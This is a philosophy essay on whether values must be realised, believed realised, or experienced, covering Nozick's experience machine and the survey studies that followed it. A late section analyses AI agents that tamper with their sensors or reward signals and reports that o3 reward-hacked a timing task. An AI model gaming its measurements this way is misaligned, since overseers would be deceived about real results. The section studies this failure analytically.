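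Tucker's *The pen, the dress, and the coat* (2016) argues that the pen cannot have final value, and neither can two other common examples in this literature, a dress of Lady Diana's and a mink coat. *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a blog post about Tucker's argument, gives the standard at issue, which is that something has final value only if caring about it for its own sake would be fitting. The pen's history can be a curator's reason for caring about the pen without being the thing the curator cares about, though one may well suspect that a curator who treasures the pen really cares about the end of slavery. Similarly, people often love an old friend because of what they have been through together, and it doesn't follow that they love the shared history and not the friend. I think the pen could therefore still have final value, though this doesn't prove that it does.

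The argument from people is stronger. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, the fitting responses to a thing or a person include admiration, love, respect, protection and cherishing. They think philosophers who try to reduce the value of things to the value of states do so largely because they mistakenly assume that valuing must consist in preferring or promoting, which are responses to states of affairs.

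On this view, Tomas already has whatever worth a person has, and an honest judge would not add to it. The courts fail to respond to that worth properly, so the country lacks a way of treating people, not a valuable object. Realising justice still means changing what happens in the world, since the judge has to hear Tomas properly and decide on the evidence.

This kind of worth also can't be an amount we add up. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with Kant, who said that rational beings have a worth "above all price". If this meant that each adds infinite value to the world, our world would seem to be the best possible one simply because it contains rational beings, a conclusion Kant denied. Tucker agrees that people have a dignity that doesn't come in amounts, and therefore prefers not to call it intrinsic value.

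The original copy of the constitution may be like the pen. Perhaps people died for it, and the national museum keeps it under glass. Someone who accepts that objects can have final value could say that the document has it even while judges still sell verdicts. But this is a different value from the one its clause describes, and preserving the document does nothing to realise the value in the clause.

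An intermediate proposal makes tropes the bearers of value. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the whiteness of one sheet of paper or the fairness of one trial. In *Tropic of Value*, a later reply to critics, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find the proposal attractive for those who accept tropes, but defend the claim that the value of objects isn't reducible to the value of states. In Tomas's case, tropes give nearly the same result as concrete states, because his trial was not fair and so there is no trope of its fairness to have value.

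### Counting a good once

Tucker argues that anyone who lets both things and states have intrinsic value will count goods twice. Suppose Linus is good because he is kind. Then it must also be good that Linus is kind, because it would be absurd to accept the first claim and deny the second. That gives two goods, Linus and the fact that he is kind, where there seemed to be only one. Tucker concludes that we have to choose between things and states as the bearers of intrinsic value.

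But counting two bearers is harmless unless we add their values together. If I owe you ten pounds and write you a note saying so, the debt and the note are together worth ten pounds, not twenty. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen can treat the state's value as derived from the object's and count only the object. Ross can do the reverse and count only the fact. Either way, we have to say which value derives from which. Tucker may still find two kinds of bearer untidy, but that is a milder objection than double counting.

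Double counting is also a problem for views with only one kind of bearer. In an example adapted from the encyclopedia's entry, a court holds three fair trials in a morning, with values of 10, 20 and 30. The morning's total should be 60. But each pair of trials is also part of the morning, and the pairs have values of 30, 40 and 50. Adding these makes the total 180, even though nobody has received any more justice.

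The usual remedy is to add up only *basic* intrinsic value. On Zimmerman's account, put roughly, a state has this if it has intrinsic value and none of its proper parts does. Each trial would then count and the pairs would not, which brings the total back to 60. (This assumes that no part of a trial, such as a witness's being heard, has intrinsic value of its own. If some part does, we start from there.)

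Chisholm's view makes the sorting more laborious, because abstract states can be combined by any logical operation. For example, one state is that Tomas's trial is fair or it rains on Tuesday, and another is that his trial is not fair. It isn't obvious what value either has. Several philosophers, including Chisholm, have proposed ways to compute such values from the values of simpler states. Zimmerman argues that disjunctive and negative states have no intrinsic value to compute.

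### Values that nothing embodies

The German philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann held, by contrast, that a value does not depend on anything realising it. In *Formalism in Ethics*, published between 1913 and 1916, Scheler distinguished values from goods, which are the things that carry them. He compared values to colours. Red is the same quality whether or not any particular thing is red, and the value of friendship is unaffected if my friend turns out to be false. On this view, justice is a value even if the judges are unjust.

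Hartmann (1882–1950) extended this picture in his *Ethics* of 1926. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann*, he wrote on ethics, history and art, but his chief interest was ontology, the study of what there is. This interest shows in his theory of value. *The Seinsollen* ("the ought-to-be"), a critical lecture from the Gifford series in Scotland, describes Hartmann's values as timeless essences that exist whether or not anything in the actual world embodies them. Whether there are such essences is a question for metaphysics, and how Hartmann connects them with the actual world matters more here.

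He first describes an *ideal* ought-to-be, which every value has whether or not it is realised. Fair trials ideally ought to be, both in countries with honest judges and in Tomas's. He then adds a *positive* ought-to-be, which arises when there is a gap between a value and how things are. Fair trials positively ought to be in Tomas's country because they are missing there.

For Hartmann, a value cannot reform a court by itself, so people must act on it. Suppose Vera, a court clerk, finds the ledger in which the judge records his bribes. She can see that the trials are unfair, and she can copy the pages and get them to someone who will act. Once a person like Vera can act on the demand for fair trials, what ought to be becomes something that somebody ought to *do*. In the *Ethics*, Hartmann counts foresight, freedom and the ability to pursue purposes effectively among the values found in a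 person, and Vera would need all of these.

Some values can be realised without people. The encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value discusses Krister Bykvist's example of happy egrets in a world with nobody to welcome their happiness. If their happiness is good, it is good without anyone there to notice or promote it. Hartmann's account of persons is best read as an account of how unrealised values come to make demands and begin to affect the world.

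*Nicolai Hartmann* (2002), an essay subtitled "Proper Ethics is Atheistic", adds that on Hartmann's view we mostly become aware of values through emotion, and feel their demands more strongly when things are not as they ought to be or when good things are threatened. This seems true of judicial honesty, which people with honest judges rarely think about until a minister tries to pack the bench.

So even values that exist ideally are directed at reality. *The Seinsollen* quotes Hartmann's remark that the ideal ought-to-be "sanctions reality when it exists, and intends it when it does not exist". Values differ in this respect from circularity, another timeless essence, because something has gone wrong if no court anywhere is just, but not if nothing in the world is a perfect circle. Scheler's formal principles, which he took over from Franz Brentano, imply the same. They state that the existence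 of a positive value is itself a positive value and its non-existence a negative one, which would make no sense if it didn't matter whether anything embodied the value.

Hartmann's critic in the Gifford lecture agrees that a thing has worth only if it exists, but denies that something ought to exist, or that anyone is obliged to produce it, just because it would be good if it existed. The lecturer also thinks there is no separate ideal ought-to-be. If a value is already embodied, there is nothing left to demand, and if it isn't, the ideal demand is the same as the positive one.

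Hartmann can fairly reply to the second point that the same thing makes us protest about Tomas's courts and approve of honest ones, and that "ideal ought-to-be" is a name for what the two attitudes have in common. We do say that an honest court is as it ought to be. The lecturer has noticed this way of talking, but takes it to express a value judgement and no real obligation. The dispute is then partly about what "ought" means.

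The lecturer's first point, that an obligation always needs somebody to have it, is harder to answer. The lecturer supports it by considering what a person should do in a corrupt society, and quotes E. F. Carritt, who could not see how what I ought to do here and now could depend on what would be true in circumstances that don't exist. In a just country, Vera should take the ledger to the chief judge, but in hers the chief judge takes a share of the bribes, so she should find an honest journalist instead. Her duty depends on how things are as well as on the ideal. Hartmann could accept this, because the positive ought-to-be depends on the actual gap between the ideal and reality, but Vera still can't learn what to do with the ledger from a description of perfect justice.

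### Courts that are partly just

Courts are seldom wholly corrupt, so suppose that forty of every hundred trials in the country are fair. If the bearer of value is the state of affairs that every trial is fair, that state does not obtain, and ninety-nine fair trials in a hundred would realise it no more than none would. If the bearers are particular trials, the country has forty goods for every hundred trials. Zimmerman's and Tucker's views therefore handle partial realisation more easily, and Lemos can do so too if he counts the facts about each trial.

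How far a value has been realised is different from how much good that does. Let r be the share of the project completed, from 0 to 1, and V(r) the value of completing that share. If the project is to cure a hundred people of a painful illness, a reasonable first guess is V(r) = r × V(1), meaning that curing half of them does half the good. For a bridge, V(r) may be 0 until the last span is in place.

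For justice, V can't depend on r alone. Two countries might each have forty fair trials in a hundred. In the first, who gets an honest judge is a matter of luck. In the second, only members of the president's clan get fair trials. Most people would think the second country worse, although r is 0.4 in both. Ross gave a similar example of a good person and a bad person, one happy and the other unhappy. He thought it better for the good person to be the happy one, although the amounts of virtue and happiness are the same either way.

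Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities, meaning that we can't assume a whole is worth the sum of its parts. He also held that each part keeps its own intrinsic value wherever it occurs. He could therefore say that a clan member's fair trial is as good as anyone's but contributes to a worse whole. Jonathan Dancy goes further and allows the value of the part itself to change with its surroundings, even from good to bad. Tucker would keep the value in concrete facts and count the relations between the trials among those facts. This seems enough to explain why the second country is worse, because one of the facts about it is that the clan gets what others are denied.

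Some values are partly realised in one respect and not at all in another. If Ana burns eleven of her brother's diaries unread but reads a page of the twelfth, she has protected most of his privacy but broken her promise. Values can also conflict with each other. Hartmann's *Ethics* discusses such conflicts. For example, if honest judges shorten hearings to clear a backlog, they reach verdicts sooner but less carefully, and there may be no way to realise both speed and care in full.

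Even the clause in the constitution is worth something, because lawyers can cite it and Tomas's daughter may use it to win back the field after the next election. Tomas is also arguably better off than if the law openly denied him the right, because a judge who cheats him has to hide it. These are real features of the country, so the realisation claim allows them to be good. But Tomas can have all of them and still lose his field to a bribe, and he won't get it back just because people in the capital believe the courts are fair.

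### Goods in novels and possible worlds

A novelist in Tomas's country might write about a country where the judges are honest and a farmer very like Tomas keeps his field. This is good in the story, but it does not add a fair trial to the actual world. The book may have value of its own because it is well written or comforts its readers, and those would be facts about the actual world.

A merely possible good can give people a reason to act. A real appeal court could return Tomas's field, unlike the fictional farmer's. There would be no point in appealing unless we could say that his getting it back would be better than his not getting it back, but this requires only the value the result *would* have. Tucker treats whole possible worlds the same way. Strictly speaking, no merely possible world is good, and when we ask how good one is, we are asking which facts would exist if it were actual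 and how good they would be.

It is less clear whether the absence of a possible good is bad. By Scheler's principle, the non-existence of a positive value is a negative value, which suggests that every missing good counts against the world. Tucker's view suggests otherwise, because without a fact there is nothing to have a negative value. For the courts this makes little practical difference, because Tomas has suffered an actual wrong, and we can count that against the country without also counting the absence of a fair trial.

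Scheler's and Tucker's views differ more where nobody has been wronged. Suppose an island has no inhabitants, though people could have lived there happily. Scheler's principle seems to imply that the empty island is to that extent bad. On Tucker's view, happy islanders would have been good, but their absence is not bad. I find Tucker's view easier to believe, since things haven't gone badly for anyone. But someone who thinks an empty universe would be a tragedy has a reason to side with Scheler.

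## Is it enough to believe that a value has been realised?

People in the capital who believe the courts are fair are wrong about what happens to other people. A harder case is someone who wrongly believes she has what she wants in her own life and never finds out.

### Fulfilment and felt satisfaction

Ana burns a box in her garden without looking inside, believing that it contains the diaries she wants to destroy, and goes to bed at peace. Her cousin Marta, who brought the box down from the flat, had filled it with old newspapers, and the diaries are in Marta's drawer.

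A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens. Ana wanted the diaries to burn unread, and they haven't burned, so her desire is unfulfilled. Felt satisfaction is the pleasure or relief a person gets from believing that the thing has happened, and Ana has plenty of that. She could also have had fulfilment without satisfaction. If Marta had left the diaries in the box to burn and later claimed to have rescued them, Ana would have kept her promise but would lie awake believing she had broken it.

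Suppose Ana finds a scrap of newsprint in the ash and begins to doubt that the diaries were burned. She can ring Marta, or she can take a harmless pill that removes the doubt for good. If she only wanted to feel satisfied, she should take the pill, because it is certain to work and the call may bring bad news. But only the call gives her a chance to burn the diaries, and most people who meant the promise would surely ring.

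This shows what Ana wants, and she clearly hasn't got it, but it doesn't settle whether her life goes worse as a result. *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two theories that give different answers. According to the standard desire theory of well-being, a person's life goes better when the world matches her desires, so Marta's trick harmed Ana. According to a subjective version, it goes better when she *believes* she is getting what she wants, so the trick didn't harm her.

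### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against the subjective version, and against hedonism, is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick asks you to imagine that neuropsychologists can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You float in a tank with electrodes attached, and you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, you don't know that you are in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. In a 1989 version, you plug in for life and don't remember doing so.

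Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug into the machine, and gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks somebody who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. Finally, the machine confines them to a human-made world, with no contact with anything deeper.

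The second reason seems overstated, since a kind woman is still kind when she is asleep. But Nozick also imagines a transformation machine that first turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and says that you still wouldn't plug into the experience machine afterwards.

He then adds a result machine, which produces in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He finds this disturbing too, because the machine lives your life for you. Whether the right result is enough depends on exactly what a person values. If the machine gets medicine to a sick stranger, the stranger recovers just as well as if you had sent it. But if it burns the diaries, Ana hasn't kept her promise, because she promised to burn them herself.

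The 1989 passage also describes a man whose happiness depends on deception. His friends pretend to admire his art but snicker behind his back, his wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. Nozick says that the man wants the things he takes pleasure in "to be so". He is pleased because he thinks his children love him, but he values their love itself. This is a good objection to the subjective desire theory, because the belief could hardly please him as it does unless he wanted something besides the belief.

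### What follows if the refusal is sound

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares Nozick's short passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. One way to put the argument is this:

1. If only how life feels from the inside matters to a person's well-being, then nobody could do better for themselves than to live in the machine.
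2. Some people could do better for themselves by living outside it.
3. So something besides how life feels from the inside matters to well-being.

The argument is valid, and a hedonist has little reason to dispute the first premise, given how well Nozick's machine works. The second is harder to support. Most people would refuse the machine, but this doesn't entail that refusing is good for them. Buscicchi notes that most people also value wealth, and it doesn't follow that something is wrong with someone who doesn't. He thinks the refusal works better as evidence that reality is good for people, if that is the best explanation of why it matters to so many of them.

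If the second premise is true, hedonism about well-being is false, along with every other theory on which only states of mind count. But contact with reality might still matter much less than pleasure. The argument also does not show which of Nozick's three reasons is correct, or whether a good that nobody experiences can count at all.

The argument also doesn't bear directly on the realisation claim. A hedonist who plugs into the machine feels real pleasure, so what she values is actually realised there, not merely believed to be. Nozick and the hedonist disagree about *which* things have value. A person who values friendship, by contrast, would only believe that she had friends in the machine.

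Desire theorists usually think they escape the experience machine argument, since most people want a real life and the machine would frustrate that want. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions this. One problem is the minority who would like to plug in. On the standard desire theory, their lives would go better in the machine, and someone whose desires all concern her own feelings could not have an unfulfilled desire there. Nozick saw that he should not rest his case on what people happen to want. He says that the connection to actuality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. Most people's refusal to plug in is not enough to support this stronger claim.

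### Reversing the choice

For decades philosophers mostly took the refusal for granted. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, suspected that people refused only because they were attached to the life they had. To test this, he reversed the case. In his story, as retold by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man in sunglasses arrives on a Saturday morning, explains that your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to unplug.

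De Brigard varied the life that awaited people outside the machine, with 24 students for each version. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent still did. He attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

Philosophers often make an unfair comparison between the prison result, in which only three of the 24 students chose reality, and Nozick's case, in which a large majority choose it. Hardly anyone thinks that contact with reality is worth a life sentence. The Monaco version is better evidence, because if people cared greatly about reality, one would expect more than half to choose it when it came with several million dollars.

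Even so, the students who stayed may not have been biased. Basil Smith (2011) pointed out that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. A man who turns down a life in Monaco because his wife is in the machine is neither irrationally attached to the status quo nor choosing pleasure over everything else. Smith also complained that the samples were small. In his own similar test, with a more varied group in two countries, 71 per cent favoured staying, compared with 59 per cent in a version of De Brigard's test that stressed how different life outside would be.

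De Brigard's reversal has another limitation. If people prefer whatever they already have, that preference exaggerates the appeal of reality in Nozick's version and of the machine in De Brigard's.

### Boris and the other later experiments

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to write a version of the thought experiment that favoured neither side. He surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students in New Zealand, and each student answered one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who answered Nozick's original scenario, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality.

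In the most altered scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose one kind of life for good, and he will not remember choosing. This time 54.5 per cent said that he should take the machine. (Weijers's notes mention 77 respondents, which fits that percentage better than the 82 that a later paper gives.)

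The scenario changed several things at once, so this result supports De Brigard less strongly than it appears to. In a set of workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks down the rise of about 40 percentage points in support for the machine. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger rather than oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change was aimed directly at status quo bias, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken it. Weijers concluded that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

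Hindriks and Douven (2018) instead changed the technology from a machine to an "experience pill" with similar effects on how people felt. Buscicchi reports that 53 per cent of their respondents would take the pill, while 29 per cent would accept the machine. This may partly be because pills are more familiar than tanks. The pill also leaves a person with her real friends and job, and changes only how she feels about them. So the result is compatible with Nozick's view, since more people accept artificial pleasure when they don't have to give up contact with the real world. Buscicchi thinks the pill raises the separate question of whether feelings should fit the situation.

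Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris gets far more pleasure from the machine than from reality. Someone who thinks reality is good in itself could still advise him to plug in if she thinks pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this, since the machine was much less popular when the alternative was Monaco than when it was prison. Rowland therefore made Boris's two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online which he should choose. Seventy-three said the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

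Buscicchi objects that Rowland offered no "equally good" option. He also raises the "freebie problem". Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that reality adds nothing to Boris's life. There is still a 5 per cent chance that it adds something, and he loses no happiness by choosing it, so you should tell him to choose it. Someone almost convinced of hedonism would therefore give the same answer as Nozick.

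Rowland anticipated the first objection. Respondents had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose, while most said that reality matters in itself. This is a decent reply about the missing option, but the freebie problem remains, because an experiment in which people give up nothing to get reality can't measure how much they care about it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that the real life seems better in comparisons of this kind because it does some good for others, which is a moral advantage and not a benefit to the person living it.

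Weijers's slides include two later results. Among 140 Americans surveyed online, 42 per cent said that accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. The figure was 68 per cent among 101 others who read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. These findings have not been peer reviewed, but they suggest that much of what people value in reality is the people in it. This gives Nozick some support, because a person who would rather have her actual sister than an improved copy cares about more than how her life feels.

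Inglis (2021), the only one of these studies from a Chinese university, had a very different result. It described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this was a good future to aim for. But the question was about everybody's future, not one person's well-being, and some respondents may have found the pleasure dull or disgusting to imagine.

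### What surveys can and cannot show

Many people who refuse the machine do so for reasons that Nozick told them to ignore. According to Buscicchi, 34 per cent of those who chose reality in Weijers's test of the original case showed imaginative resistance, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much, since Guido Löhr (2018) found some failure of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople who did.

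These failures don't explain the whole refusal, though. In Weijers's test, 66 students chose reality and 13 chose the machine. If we discard 34 per cent of the 66, about 44 remain, which is still 77 per cent of the answers left. This calculation is rough, but it favours the hedonist because it discards no answers from students who chose the machine.

Some of the answers researchers set aside may also be valid. Weijers counted "the machine seems scary or unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination. Buscicchi replies that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing to plug in.

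The surveys weaken one argument for the view that reality matters, namely that everyone finds it obvious and only its truth could explain why. People's answers change with the wording of the question, who is choosing, and what they stand to lose. But a bias can lead someone to a true belief. Even if nine in ten people chose the machine, the deceived man's children still would not love him, and we would still have to ask whether their love had been worth wanting.

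### Is a simulated world a real one?

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the reasons people may be put off Nozick's experience machine, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But unlike the machine, Second Life connects its users with other people, who control most of the figures on the screen.

Nozick set aside the question of whether the machine's experiences might amount to a real world. The philosopher David Chalmers takes it up in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017), where he defends virtual realism, the view that virtual objects really exist. He thinks they are digital objects, roughly structures of data inside a computer. His main argument is based on what virtual objects cause. A virtual sword can knock down a virtual door and change what the players see. A data structure in the computer causes these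 effects, so the sword is that data structure.

Chalmers says that only some virtual things are genuine members of their kind, so a virtual sword isn't necessarily a sword. A virtual calculator really calculates, but a virtual kitten isn't a kitten, because kittens are animals. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues that people could in principle live fully valuable lives in virtual worlds. He distinguishes these worlds from Nozick's experience machine, whose user follows a program chosen in advance, whereas someone in an ordinary virtual world can make decisions and meet other people. He can answer the objection that such a world is artificial by pointing out that a city is artificial too.

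In *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?*, Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman (2019) deny that virtual objects are the data structures. They treat virtual reality as a kind of make-believe in which the computer and its images are props, like a doll in a child's game. The doll is real, but the baby the child is feeding is fictional. Likewise, when a player kills a virtual dragon, the dragon is fictional even though the data are real.

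Much of this dispute is about what the words "virtual dragon" refer to. Both sides can agree that the data exist, that no living dragon does, and that two players who talk to each other have really talked. Whether a virtual world realises a value depends mostly on which facts that value requires. If Ana puts on a headset and burns a perfect virtual copy of the diaries, she deletes some data, which on Chalmers's view is a real event, but the notebooks are still in Marta's drawer. If Ana's brother had written his diaries as files in a virtual house, deleting the files would fulfil her promise. A promise that two people make in a virtual garden is a real promise, but a simulated friend with no mind doesn't care about anyone.

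Virtual realism allows more values to be realised in a simulation, but it doesn't overcome the objections to living alone in a tank. Nozick and Chalmers disagree more sharply about a machine that everyone shares. Nozick thought a machine that gave everyone the same illusion would be less objectionable, but still objectionable, because people want actuality as well as company. Chalmers would say that its users have both if they can also choose freely.

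Chalmers holds that if we have been in a simulation all our lives, our tables and houses are still real and are made of bits. This view also makes De Brigard's surveys harder to interpret. Someone who agrees with Chalmers might stay in the experience machine precisely because they value their real home.

### The signal and the world

Theorists of artificial agents have a formal version of the same question. In the earlier formula for expected value, x stood for a possible result, but nothing in the formula fixed what counts as a result. It might be a state of the world, s, or only an observation, o, meaning whatever reaches the agent through its sensors. These give two ways to score an act *a*:

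E(U_obs | a) = Σ U_obs(o) · P(o | a)

E(U_world | a) = Σ U_world(s) · P(s | a)

Suppose a machine has to drain a flooded cellar. A sensor on the floor reads 1 when the floor is dry and 0 when it is wet. If the machine pumps, it drains the cellar with probability 0.6. It can also tamper with the sensor by lifting it out of the water, so that it reads 1 while the cellar stays flooded. Let each utility be 1 for success and 0 for failure.

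| Act | Expected utility over observations | Expected utility over world states |
|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Lift the sensor | 1 | 0 |

While the machine can only pump, the two utility functions agree, and nobody watching could tell which one it had. Once it can reach the sensor, maximising utility over observations means tampering with it. A better pump doesn't solve the problem, because even a 99 per cent chance of success is less than the certainty that tampering offers. A penalty for tampering would solve it here, but only if it lowered the score by more than 0.4.

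In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment, which the agent can program to rewrite its own observations. They considered four idealised agents: one designed to collect reward, one to reach a goal defined by observations, one to predict its observations, and one to gain knowledge. They argued that all of them would use the box except the knowledge-seeking agent, which has nothing to learn from signals it has written itself.

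"Delusion" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the cellar machine may correctly predict that the floor will stay wet. Its utility depends on the sensor's reading, and the sensor will in fact read 1. That reading is as much a fact about the world as the water is, so utility over observations satisfies the aboutness claim. In this respect the machine resembles the hedonist in the tank, who really does get the pleasure she values. If anyone made a mistake, it was the designer, who cared about the cellar but defined the machine's utility by the sensor's reading.

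Bill Hibbard (2012) replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that utility should be calculated in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world in that model. A good model of the cellar includes the sensor and predicts that lifting it will leave the water where it is, so tampering scores 0. One drawback, which Hibbard acknowledges, is that the designer must specify beforehand what in the learned model counts as a dry floor. This builds in assumptions about the environment that may be false.

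The machine's model may also be mistaken. Suppose the machine has only ever seen a reading of 1 when the floor was dry, and its model gives a 0.7 probability that lifting the sensor drains the cellar. Even on Hibbard's scheme, tampering then has an expected utility of 0.7, which is higher than that of pumping. Learning enough about sensors to bring that probability below 0.6 would correct the error and make pumping the better choice again. For a machine with utility over observations, no amount of information would make pumping the better choice. Ana's error in her garden is like the first machine's in that ringing Marta could correct it, whereas the pill that removes her doubt would be a small delusion box.

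Some trained systems have tampered in roughly this way. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program, retrieved the answer that the scoring code had already worked out and interfered with the timing. We can't tell from such behaviour alone whether either utility function describes the model.

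## Must a realised value make a difference to someone's experience?

Some values can be realised, or fail to be, without anyone noticing. According to the experience claim, this can't matter, because nothing is good or bad unless it makes a difference to someone's experience. Suppose Ana tries to burn her dead brother's diaries but burns the wrong box. The claim implies that nothing has gone wrong if she never finds out and the diaries rot unread in an attic.

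### Sidgwick's cool hour

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argues for the claim in stages. He first considers the lasting things that people call good, other than human qualities, and finds none that seems good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness". We call scenery beautiful, for example, but he says nobody would think it rational to produce natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate.

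Sidgwick then considers the movements of particles that keep a living body alive, and he can't see anything good or bad in them merely as movements. He concludes that if human life has ultimate value, the value must belong to its conscious side, and that since some consciousness is painful, only desirable consciousness is good. He seems right about the particles, but burning the diaries also looks worthless if we describe it only as a movement of particles, because that description leaves out the promise.

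A man may prefer knowing the truth to believing a comfortable fiction, even if the truth hurts more. Sidgwick says that this man wants a relation between his mind and the facts, not the feeling of knowing. If he later learns that what he believed was false, he will think he chose wrongly, although the feeling was exactly what he took it to be. Similarly, someone may choose freedom and poverty over luxurious servitude because she hates being subject to another person's will, whichever life feels better.

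Knowledge can't exist without a mind, so it is good "in relation to" consciousness. But a belief can be true or false without any difference in how the believer feels. The survey of good things therefore supports at most the claim that there is no value without consciousness somewhere. It doesn't show that every difference in value requires a difference in experience.

Sidgwick has two further arguments for the stronger claim. The first is that when we "sit down in a cool hour", in Bishop Butler's phrase, we can justify the importance of truth or freedom only by the happiness it brings. The second is that people commonly praise such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce, although he admits that some cultivated people value knowledge and art for themselves. The first argument rests on Sidgwick's own careful reflection, and other careful people have reached different conclusions.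 The second is weak evidence, since anyone who valued both knowledge and happiness would also give most praise to knowledge that makes people happy.

He also asks how we are to compare truth, beauty and freedom with one another and with happiness if they are all ultimate goods. He had found no systematic answer worth serious consideration, and the question is still hard. But goods can matter even if we can't compare them exactly. A judge has no exact way to weigh speed against care, for example, and nobody infers that either is worthless.

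### Sam Harris and the worst possible misery

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris brought a similar view to a large audience in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He argues that moral truths exist and that they concern the well-being of conscious creatures. The landscape in his title is all the ways such creatures could fare, with flourishing at the peaks and misery in the valleys. He starts from the premise that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad.

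Ryan Born, who won an essay contest for critics of the book, objected that a science of morality can't derive moral judgements from scientific descriptions alone, just as science can't show empirically that health is good. Scientists take logic for granted too, but according to Born this only directs them towards consistent theories, without dictating which ones. Harris's axiom, by contrast, fixes the most basic findings of his science in advance.

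Harris (2014) replies in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape* that physics can't justify the intellectual tools physicists use, so Born is asking for a justification no science can supply. Harris also says his axiom doesn't settle very much, since the landscape may have countless peaks, some stranger than he can imagine.

The reply is partly fair, because every inquiry has to start somewhere and ethics has few safer starting points than the badness of universal misery. But that badness shows only that some facts about experience matter, while the experience claim is that nothing else does. In the same way, a doctor can assume that health is good without assuming that it is the only good.

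Harris argues for the stronger claim that a realised value must make a difference to someone's experience. He asks what anyone could care about that would be missing from a complete account of how conscious beings thrive and suffer. Courage and honesty, he says, either have consequences for the minds involved or have no consequences at all. When an example seems to show otherwise, he looks for an overlooked effect on experience. Suppose a man kicks a puppy for fun and unknowingly saves its life by knocking it out of the path of a car. The kick still seems a bad thing to do. Harris replies that someone who enjoys kicking puppies will reliably cause misery, and may be incapable of loving his own children.

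This often works, but not for an example in which everyone's experience is the same by stipulation. The diaries are rotting because of Ana's mistake, but that doesn't affect anyone's experience. Harris doubts that any sane person cares about abstract principles apart from their effects on our lives, but Ana's brother wasn't thinking about an abstract principle when he asked her to burn the diaries.

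Harris also says that people misuse the words "good" and "evil" when they apply them to things that clearly have nothing to do with well-being. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Richard and Val Routley object to a similar move, defining "moral" or "value" so that only human interests count. An author may introduce an abbreviation for anything, but "value" is a word people already understand and don't ordinarily restrict in this way. The definition therefore contains a claim that others can reject. Harris's view is much broader because it includes all conscious creatures, but he too needs an argument for excluding everything else.

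### Two claims inside the experience claim

People often merge two questions. One is whether your life can go better or worse without any difference in your experience. The other is whether a world can be better or worse without being better or worse for anyone in it.

Suppose the same sentient beings exist in two worlds, w and v. Let Eᵢ(w) be everything that being i experiences in w, Wᵢ(w) how well i's life goes there, and V(w) how good the world is. A defender of the experience claim usually believes both of the following:

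1. If Eᵢ(w) = Eᵢ(v), then Wᵢ(w) = Wᵢ(v).
2. If Wᵢ(w) = Wᵢ(v) for every being i, then V(w) = V(v).

According to claim 1, lives that feel the same are equally good for the people living them. According to claim 2, how good a world is depends only on how well the lives in it go. Together, the claims imply that two worlds are equally good if everyone's experience is the same in both.

So anyone who thinks it is a pity that the diaries rotted has to reject at least one of these claims. If it is a pity because Ana's brother is worse off, claim 1 is false. If it is a pity even though he is no worse off, claim 2 is false.

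### Can a life go worse without anyone noticing?

Philosophers call claim 1 the experience requirement. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) states it as the claim that an event can be good or bad for you only if your experience would have been different without it. He quotes Shelly Kagan, who asks how something could benefit a person if it never touches or alters her. That question has some force, but it concerns a slightly different requirement, because something can alter a person without making any difference to her experience. For example, a tiny stroke might destroy the Latin a woman learned at school, but if she never tries to use it again, her experience will be the same as it would have been without the stroke.

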